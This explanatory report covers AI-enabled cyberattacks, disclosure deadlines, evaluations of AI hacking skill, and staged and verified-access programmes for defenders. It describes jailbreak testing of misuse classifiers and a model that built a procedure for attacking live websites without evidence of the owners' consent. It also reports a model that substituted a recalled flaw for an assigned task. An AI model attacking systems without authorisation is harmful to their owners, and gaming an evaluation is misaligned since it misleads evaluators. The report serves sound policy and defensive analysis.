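# Staged release, early access for defenders and hardened enclaves against AI-enabled cyberattacks

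## How software flaws are found, attacked and fixed, and what AI changes

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program or its setup that lets someone make a computer system do something it should not, such as hand over private data or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only users who install it. Almost every large program contains flaws that nobody has noticed. Some flaws have gone unnoticed in widely used code for decades because finding them took expertise that few people have.

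AI models can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser for the browser's maker can also find it for an attacker. Three strategies aim to limit the harm. Developers can release their strongest models in stages, they can give trusted defenders access first, and operators can isolate and harden essential services. How well these strategies work depends on what happens between the day someone finds a flaw and the day the last user installs the fix.

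### The life of a flaw

On 23 March 2026, Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori privately reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Lee had found it partly with Theori's AI-assisted scanning tool. The flaw, known as Copy Fail, lets a user with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. According to the timeline in Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*, the kernel's developers had patches under review within two days and added the fix to the main version of the kernel on 1 April.

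Few organisations run that main version, though. Most run distributions, packaged versions of Linux that companies and volunteers maintain, and each distribution has to adopt the fix and pass it on. When the flaw became public on 29 April, some major distributions had not yet shipped an update, and a reportedly reliable exploit was available to anyone, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. Two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. The repair had taken nine days, but after four weeks its delivery was still incomplete.

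Attackers and defenders race first to find a software flaw and later to make use of its patch. An attacker who finds the flaw first has a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or that is attacked before a fix exists, so victims have no patch to install. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites figures showing that such flaws stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after the attack is noticed. The gap between the median and the mean implies that a minority stay open for a very long time. Once a patch exists, attackers try to work out what it repaired, and users are safe only if they install it before attackers can exploit the flaw.

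### Private reports and the 90-day deadline

Lee's private report followed a custom called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's vendor about a flaw and publishes it only after allowing time for a fix, by convention about 90 days. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out the rules that this Google team of flaw-hunters followed from 2021 until November 2026. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published on day 90, unless the vendor could finish the patch within a 14-day grace period. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor had 7 days instead of 90.

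The 90-day deadline is a compromise. Publication helps attackers. Mosk cites earlier research which found that attacks on a flaw can rise by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. But a vendor with no deadline can leave a flaw open indefinitely, and anyone else who finds it can exploit users who have had no warning. Ninety days seemed about right when a second person was unlikely to find the flaw within that time and when it took real effort to work out the flaw from its patch, but AI has weakened both assumptions.

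### What a patch gives away

A patch is a set of changed lines of code, and the changes point to the mistake. Suppose a program reads files that state their own length, and the old version used that length without checking it. The patch adds a check. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new check, infer that the old version accepts a false length, and build a file that contains one. The comparison is easy with open-source software because developers publish their changes. With closed software, an attacker must first reverse engineer the finished program, which means working backwards from the code the computer runs to the code the programmers wrote.

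A second Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, shows how early the leak can happen. Hyunwoo Kim reported it privately on 30 April 2026, under an embargo that was to last until 12 May. On 7 May, according to The Record, a third party independently published an exploit, and Kim released a full write-up the same day at the maintainers' request, although no patch was ready. *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, published by iTnews, reports that a developer who goes by Trevor had spotted the weakness in a code commit, a recorded change to the source code that anyone can read, without knowing about the embargo.

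Language models make it fast and easy to find a flaw by reading its patch. In *Policy and Disclosure*, which announces new rules for Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) argues that attackers can now do this almost at once, and that "zero patch-to-exploitation time is a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how they behave. If attackers need no time to decode a fix, users are exposed for the whole patch gap, which is the time between the fix's release and its installation. Silvanovich adds that several parties, some of them malicious, are now more likely to find the same flaw independently, which also makes it riskier to keep a flaw private for long.

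Project Zero has therefore dropped the extra 30 days. It will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). Previously, if a vendor shipped a fix on day 83, the details stayed secret until day 113. The 90-day window will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

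The AI developer Anthropic, which reports large numbers of flaws found by its own models, is moving in the same direction. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. The two organisations differ on when to publish full technical details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day wait after a patch is released, while Silvanovich thinks such a wait creates a false sense of secrecy. Silvanovich is probably right about attackers with a capable model, but the wait may still slow down attackers who have no such model and would otherwise copy an attack from the published details.

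### Why the defender's path is longer

After a flaw is reported, protecting users takes several steps that an attacker never has to do. The maker must confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, and ship it. If the flaw is in a shared component, every product that uses the component needs its own update. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", and Copy Fail was in it for most of April. Then each user has to install the update, which can require stopping the machine if it is a factory controller or a hospital server.

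Attackers need only one success, such as an exploit that works on one unpatched machine, while defence has to be reliable. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected the usual arguments that attackers have the upper hand, and several come down to this difference or to the greater bureaucracy defenders face. An exploit that crashes nine targets is still useful to an attacker if it opens the tenth, but a faulty patch can take down the system it was supposed to protect. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, also worries that defenders may be unable to afford to run the most capable models across everything they have to protect, while an attacker pays to run them only on the part it has chosen to target.

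The backlog of unpatched flaws is already large. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. The company may have missed some patches, but even a patch in the project's code must still be released and installed before it protects users.

Lohn lists as many advantages for defenders as for attackers. Defenders decide how their networks are laid out and can watch what happens inside them. To take over a whole organisation, an intruder has to get past many barriers in a row, and each success gives the defender another chance to notice. The saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once is true of a single flaw on a single machine. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will favour attack or defence.

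### What models can do now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and its tests of Claude Mythos Preview became a common reference point. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI's tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

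Such exercises test skills one at a time, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed the attack. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns the technology that runs industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part rather than the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

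These networks were easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked the usual defensive tools. The model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so an attack that a security team would have stopped partway through could still count as a success. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access, but could not tell from these tests whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

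OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting with an ordinary user's rights.

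The security firm Irregular also tested Astra, on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely deployed database system. It solved none in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its browser exploit worked with the browser's sandbox (the layer that contains a break-in) switched off. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can defeat some hardened software, sandbox included, but Irregular's wider set of targets suggests that strong defences still stop it much of the time.

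Outside the test suites, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year, according to Silvanovich.

### Three ways to change the race

Staged release means making a model available in steps, to more people or with fewer limits at each step. The aim is to change who has the capability. The limits are mostly safeguards: training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, filters that catch misuse, and monitoring of accounts. OpenAI released Astra broadly in September 2026 with safeguards, but at first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A developer can tighten such limits only while the model runs on servers the developer controls, so it cannot tighten them on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and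 run. It also has no control over what its competitors release.

Defender-first access means giving a model or tool to people who protect systems before others can use it. It aims to speed up fixes by letting defenders search their code with a model that attackers lack, so they can patch flaws before anyone attacks them. Their head start is how long they keep that advantage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Mythos Preview to selected makers of critical software on the reasoning that similar capabilities would soon spread and defenders had to act before they did. A restricted launch can serve as both staged release and defender-first access, but one can fail while the other succeeds. For example, a developer might keep a model away from attackers while the chosen defenders find flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Verified access is a broader variant in which a developer loosens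 a model's limits for any user whose identity and purpose it has checked. Differential access is the general name for shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers.

A hardened enclave is a small, strongly protected group of systems that keeps a critical service running when attackers hit or cut off the networks around it. Critical services are those whose failure endangers life or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and communications. Defenders who build enclaves assume that some flaws will stay unpatched, and use their control over the network's layout to limit what an attacker can reach. A water company, for example, might control its pumps from a few machines that have no route to the office network, so that an intruder who takes over the office cannot get from there to the pumps. Control over the layout matters because, as AISI's corporate simulation shows,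 an attack that depends on a chain of steps fails if the defender removes a step that the attacker cannot replace.

Some people would give the strongest models to a few selected defenders first, some would open them to every defender who can pass a check, and others would focus on isolating and hardening critical services, since capable models may reach attackers whatever developers do. People also disagree about who should choose the defenders. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts: whether a head start protects anyone, whether flaws can be fixed as fast as they are found, how soon attackers will have equally good models, whether safeguards stop determined misuse, and whether a hospital or a power grid can run while cut off from everything around it.

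## The case for giving the strongest models to selected defenders first

Anthropic has made the fullest case for giving a powerful model first to a few organisations chosen by its developer. It argues that competitors will soon have equally capable models, that nobody has good enough safeguards to sell such a model to the public, and that fixing widely used software protects everyone who depends on it.

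Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models in the class of Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. An earlier draft, which Anthropic leaked by accident, described a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

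If that forecast is right, no single developer can keep the capability from attackers for long, and it can only choose how to use the months before the capability spreads. Giving the model to selected defenders first lets them spend that time fixing software flaws. Selling it to everyone at once would give defenders no head start, and withholding it would leave the flaws in place until someone finds them with a rival's model.

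The argument about safeguards explains why those defenders should be few. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model to cause severe harm. Such safeguards are hard to build because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to find weak points by attacking its systems, needs working exploits as much as a criminal does, so a filter strict enough to stop the criminal also gets in the tester's way. A developer that picks its users avoids much of this difficulty because it knows who is asking.

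A small group of well-chosen organisations can protect much of the world's software, because so many products share the same code. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so run a fake bank site that looked real to its visitors. One patch to wolfSSL can protect every device whose maker passes it on. Each extra user adds some risk that someone will steal or misuse the model, which is a reason to keep the group small. This protection depends on the patches arriving, and a fix in shared code can take weeks to reach the people who need it, as happened with Copy Fail.

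### A precedent from 2019

OpenAI had tried something similar seven years earlier. On 14 February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but declined to publish it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote it. OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model instead and called this an "experiment" in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

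In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions of the model, with pauses for people to study each one and discuss its effects. The first version had 124 million parameters, the May version 355 million and the August version 774 million, and the full model followed in November. OpenAI also gave selected partners early access to the larger versions, and by August four research organisations were analysing the full model. Researchers at Cornell, for example, studied how easily its text could mislead people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute explored how terrorists and extremists might use it.

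OpenAI knew the delay would be short. It had said at the start that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to MIT Technology Review, it also concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating. The lack of misuse is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the result would have been the same if the model had never been very dangerous.

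GPT-2 is also an imperfect precedent. OpenAI's partners could study how people might misuse fake text, but they could not fix the public's vulnerability to it. A delay has a clearer purpose with cyberattacks, because defenders can use it to fix software flaws. OpenAI also published each version of GPT-2 for anyone to download, so it could not withdraw a version after release, whereas Anthropic can withdraw access to Mythos.

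### How Project Glasswing began

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Many of these partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and let them scan open-source projects as well as their own code.

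Anthropic expected the partners to use the model to defend their own systems. They could search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure laptops and other devices on their networks, and run penetration tests. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

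Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security. It gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much. Partners could use them to write patches as well as to find flaws, but credits do not pay the volunteers who have to review those patches.

The company promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and published a first update after about six weeks. The company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects.

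Anthropic said at the launch that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to release later models of the same class widely, but only after it had developed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards on a less dangerous model.

### An outside argument for the restriction

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was not part of the programme but supported it on the day of the launch. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but thought the caution was justified and that being left out was a reasonable trade for giving trusted teams extra time.

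Some of the evidence came from open-source maintainers who had no product to promote. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obvious rubbish until about a month earlier, when they became real. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on reports, many of them very good. Willison also checked Anthropic's claim that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. OpenBSD's public records showed a patch dated 25 March, and the code around the changed line was 27 years old.

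That check confirms that the flaw was real and old. The maintainers' accounts are better evidence that defenders needed to act quickly than that Anthropic needed to restrict Mythos Preview, because most of the people sending those reports probably had no access to it and were using models already on sale. If so, the surge in reports began before Project Glasswing, and organisations outside the programme also needed help.

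A comparison from Anthropic, quoted by Willison, better supports the restriction. Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic accepts that generally available models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The restriction therefore kept a far better tool for turning flaws into attacks away from criminals, while software makers without access could still find and fix many of their own mistakes. In April, at least, it probably hindered attackers more than it hindered the defenders who were left out.

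### From 50 organisations to 200

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The first group was mostly technology companies, and the second included more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

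Anthropic required each member of this group to be an organisation whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. For most members, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how well the group met either condition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access.

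Anthropic also acknowledged in the announcement that a hand-picked list has limits, because hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The company took two months to get from 50 organisations to 200, so it could not reach that many by choosing them one at a time. Selecting defenders makes sense as a first step, but even by Anthropic's account, broader access has to follow.

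### General sale behind a filter

On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave members of Project Glasswing Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When they flag a request about hacking, an older, weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic switched the cybersecurity classifiers off for Glasswing members.

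Anthropic had made safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably its most important condition for this wider release. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had such safeguards. On 9 June it declared its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

The company published test results to support this. Outside testers, offered rewards for success, spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a way around the safeguards that works on many kinds of request) and found none. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing.

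Anthropic met only a weaker form of its condition. It conceded that probably nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and said it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they used one on a large scale. That standard may be sensible, but it is lower than reliable prevention. The condition had no measurable pass mark, and Anthropic itself decided when it had passed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if the safeguards are easy to break, Fable 5 could be about as dangerous as the model without safeguards, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

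Anthropic had also said that safeguards needed to be precise enough not to get in the way of honest work, but it openly fell short of that. It set the classifiers conservatively, and they diverted some harmless requests, although they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A product manager at the company told Axios that this would affect some legitimate security work.

Until June, the selected defenders had a model that nobody outside the programme could use. The release then let anyone buy the same model behind a filter, so the defenders' head start over attackers depended on the filter as well as on how quickly Anthropic's rivals caught up. A US government order soon took both versions offline temporarily, but Anthropic kept the same division between public and restricted access when they returned. On 1 September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for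 vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Results without direct access, then a tiered programme

On 21 August Anthropic extended the benefits of Mythos 5 to more defenders without giving them direct access to it. Business customers could now run the model inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and suggests patches. Anthropic also began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products, and added $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

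Anthropic extended the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders on the condition that customers would receive only a finished result, such as a patch or a security alert, and could not give the model their own instructions. Direct access carries the greatest risk, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), because a malicious user can then steer the model towards an attack. Claude Security meets the condition because customers only choose which of their code to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A dishonest customer could still learn about a flaw in a shared library from the list, but would have to write the exploit without help from Mythos 5.

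For six months, only organisations that Anthropic had picked could use a Mythos model directly for security work. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced this invitation list with an expanded Cyber Verification Program, to which security professionals can apply. The program's three tiers all include Mythos 5.1.

Applicants now have to show who they are, what security work they do and how they protect their access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program sets stricter requirements for higher levels of access. Members of Project Glasswing move to a tier called Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government review each new applicant in depth. Existing members don't need new approval for current models, so Anthropic is relying on the checks it made when they joined.

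### The pause in general release

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) and pushed back some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the reason: Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, and it would hold back general release until it had improved them. The same condition had applied in April, and this time Anthropic judged that it had not met it.

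In the same essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions and values). This delay is separate from the pause in general release, which lasts until the classifiers improve. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the training delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

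The pause is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's condition can delay a launch and cost the company money. Anthropic was judging the safeguards on Fable 5 against the needs of stronger models, so the pause does not show that those safeguards had failed. But it suggests that a developer has to meet the condition again with each new model, because a filter that is good enough for one may be too weak for the next. Anthropic is still the only judge of whether it has met the condition.

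The pause also binds only Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one company's responsible practices put pressure on others to adopt them, because companies compete for staff and customers. But Anthropic originally argued for selecting defenders on the grounds that rivals would soon have equally capable models and might release them without safeguards. If a rival does so during the pause, attackers will not need Anthropic's model, and defenders will be protected only by the fixes and defences they already have in place.

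## The case for wider access for verified defenders

Anthropic itself says that hundreds of thousands of defenders will probably need the most advanced tools, and picking defenders one by one cannot reach that many. Supporters of wider access want developers to set conditions that any honest defender can meet, check applicants, and loosen the model's limits to suit each person's work.

OpenAI has made the fullest case for wider access for verified defenders. A week after Glasswing began, the company wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so a developer that knows who is asking can allow work that a filter would otherwise block.

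In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI also expected many developers to offer models with strong hacking skills soon, some of them open-weight. Anthropic used much the same forecast to justify starting with a small group. OpenAI used it to argue for wider access, reasoning that if attackers will soon have such models anyway, every defender who is left out will face them unprepared.

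Hospitals, utilities and port authorities are the defenders most likely to be left out. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which run vital systems or hold sensitive data but spend little on security and lose skilled staff to richer employers such as banks. Many have been safe partly because human attackers were scarce, and cheap AI attacks could end that. Patches from Glasswing's members help a hospital that installs them, but they don't fix a server the hospital has set up badly or a program that only a few hospitals use.

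### The differential access framework

Ee and Kraprayoon helped to develop the idea of differential access in *Asymmetry by Design*, a May 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report describes three approaches, which become stricter as a model gets better at hacking.

- **Promote Access** means getting a capability to as many defenders as possible, by publishing it openly or by offering subsidies and early access. It suits capabilities that carry little risk, including those that attackers can already get from open-weight models.
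- **Manage Access** means checking who the users are and controlling which capabilities each of them gets. It costs more to run and reaches fewer people, so the developer may favour defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
- **Deny by Default** means giving access only to a select few, after strict vetting and under constant monitoring. It is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would let a user attack like a state's own hackers.

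To choose among them, a developer first assesses what the model, and any tools other companies build on it, could do for attackers and defenders. It then sets a goal, such as reducing the number of flaws in widely used open-source libraries, and looks for defenders who can help reach it. It rates those defenders on maturity (how securely they can use the model) and criticality (how much other people depend on them). A large cloud provider scores high on both, and a small shop low on both. A rural hospital is a harder case because it is critical but immature, and a finished security product may serve it better than the model itself.

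How widely a developer should share a tool that writes exploits depends on what the tool can do. If it can only reproduce attacks on old, published flaws, as free tools already do, restricting it would hinder defenders and barely slow attackers, so the developer should promote it. If it can turn a newly reported flaw into a working exploit within hours, the developer should manage access. Security researchers need such exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, but a criminal could use them before users install the patch. In one of the institute's sample schemes for this case, the developer gives the tool to many vetted researchers and monitors how they use it. If the tool can break into well-defended systems through flaws that nobody knows about, the developer should deny access by default. The tool's owner can still use it to run simulated attacks on behalf of other organisations and share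 only the findings with them.

Defenders therefore benefit even under the strictest approach. IAPS objects that developers usually base access decisions on how people might misuse a capability, without asking whether defenders could safely use it. Refusing everyone access does not keep the capability from attackers for good, because they may steal a model, build their own or wait for an open-weight one. Defenders would then face a kind of attack they had never been able to practise against. This reasoning depends on attackers getting the capability fairly soon. If it were likely to stay with one developer for many years, refusing everyone would harm defenders much less.

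The framework is compatible with Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the 2025 report proposed a small "rapid response force" of organisations at the centre of the software supply chain, and named several of the companies that Anthropic later chose. IAPS treats such a group as one of several options, to be chosen according to the model and the goal.

### OpenAI's programme, from identity checks to Daybreak

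On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities. High is one level below Critical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack, but it added misuse filters as a precaution.

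Because those filters would also catch honest security work, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day. Individuals could verify their identity online. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) reports that this meant submitting a photo of a government ID to the identity-checking company Persona. Companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a model with even fewer limits could ask to join an invitation-only programme. At first OpenAI saw Trusted Access as an exception to normal use. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the goal is for very few users to need to join it.

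By April the exception had become OpenAI's main plan. The company announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added higher tiers for users willing to undergo more verification. The highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to reverse engineer compiled programs. OpenAI wanted "clear, objective criteria" and automated checks to govern access, but for this more permissive model it still relied more on its own judgement of users, limiting access to security firms, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

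GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI now had three levels of access, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answers differed. One user asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a test server for it. The user then asked the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a procedure for attacking live targets and tried it on the test server.

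That last request included no evidence that the website's owner had agreed to the test. OpenAI relied on user vetting, rules about approved uses and monitoring to ensure the owner's consent. The preview model was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5, since OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse fewer requests. TestingCatalog reports that a full version, which OpenAI described as more capable, came out on 22 June.

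On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models, at that time GPT-5.6 Sol, without the external filters that screen requests. It is meant for most defenders, to help them look for flaws, analyse malware, respond to break-ins and test patches. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find zero-days and to combine several exploits into one attack.

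The tiers differ greatly in what they let defenders do. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal filters and only 2% in Daybreak Blue, because the model itself still refuses such work when the filters are off. Blue makes far more difference to simpler tasks. It raised Sol's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits (minimal attacks that show a flaw is real) from 5% to 90%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A defender in the Blue tier can therefore prove that a flaw is dangerous, but needs Red to build a full attack from it.

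OpenAI also tightened its account security rules for members, since a thief who takes over a verified account gains all of its owner's access. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to use logins that a fake website cannot capture. From September, every individual in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Members also sign legal statements about their work and accept monitoring.

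### How Astra came to be rated Critical

Three days before the new tiers appeared, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a coming model, had reached the Critical level. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* pointed out that the company held back one model because of its hacking skills and then, the following Monday, released another that it had trained to refuse less. The two decisions are compatible, because OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to rate how capable a model is and Daybreak to decide who may use it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High and gave it only to people it had vetted. But a model rated High can still be dangerous. In OpenAI's own research, GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let a user gain extra privileges.

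A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions: it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems on its own, or it can carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI first looked at standard tests, which were of limited use. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' JavaScript, but some of these flaws were probably in its training data. In one task, OpenAI reports, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

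The most important evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, along with ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work in parallel). Human experts watched for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

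This evidence fits the first condition better than the second but does not fully establish either. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the supervised tests covered only two, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its wider tests. OpenAI is withholding the names of the products in its own tests while their makers fix the flaws, so outsiders cannot check how representative those products were. The rating was still a sensible precaution, because rating the model too high mostly inconveniences honest users, while rating it too low could put a tool for attacking critical systems on general sale with weaker protections.

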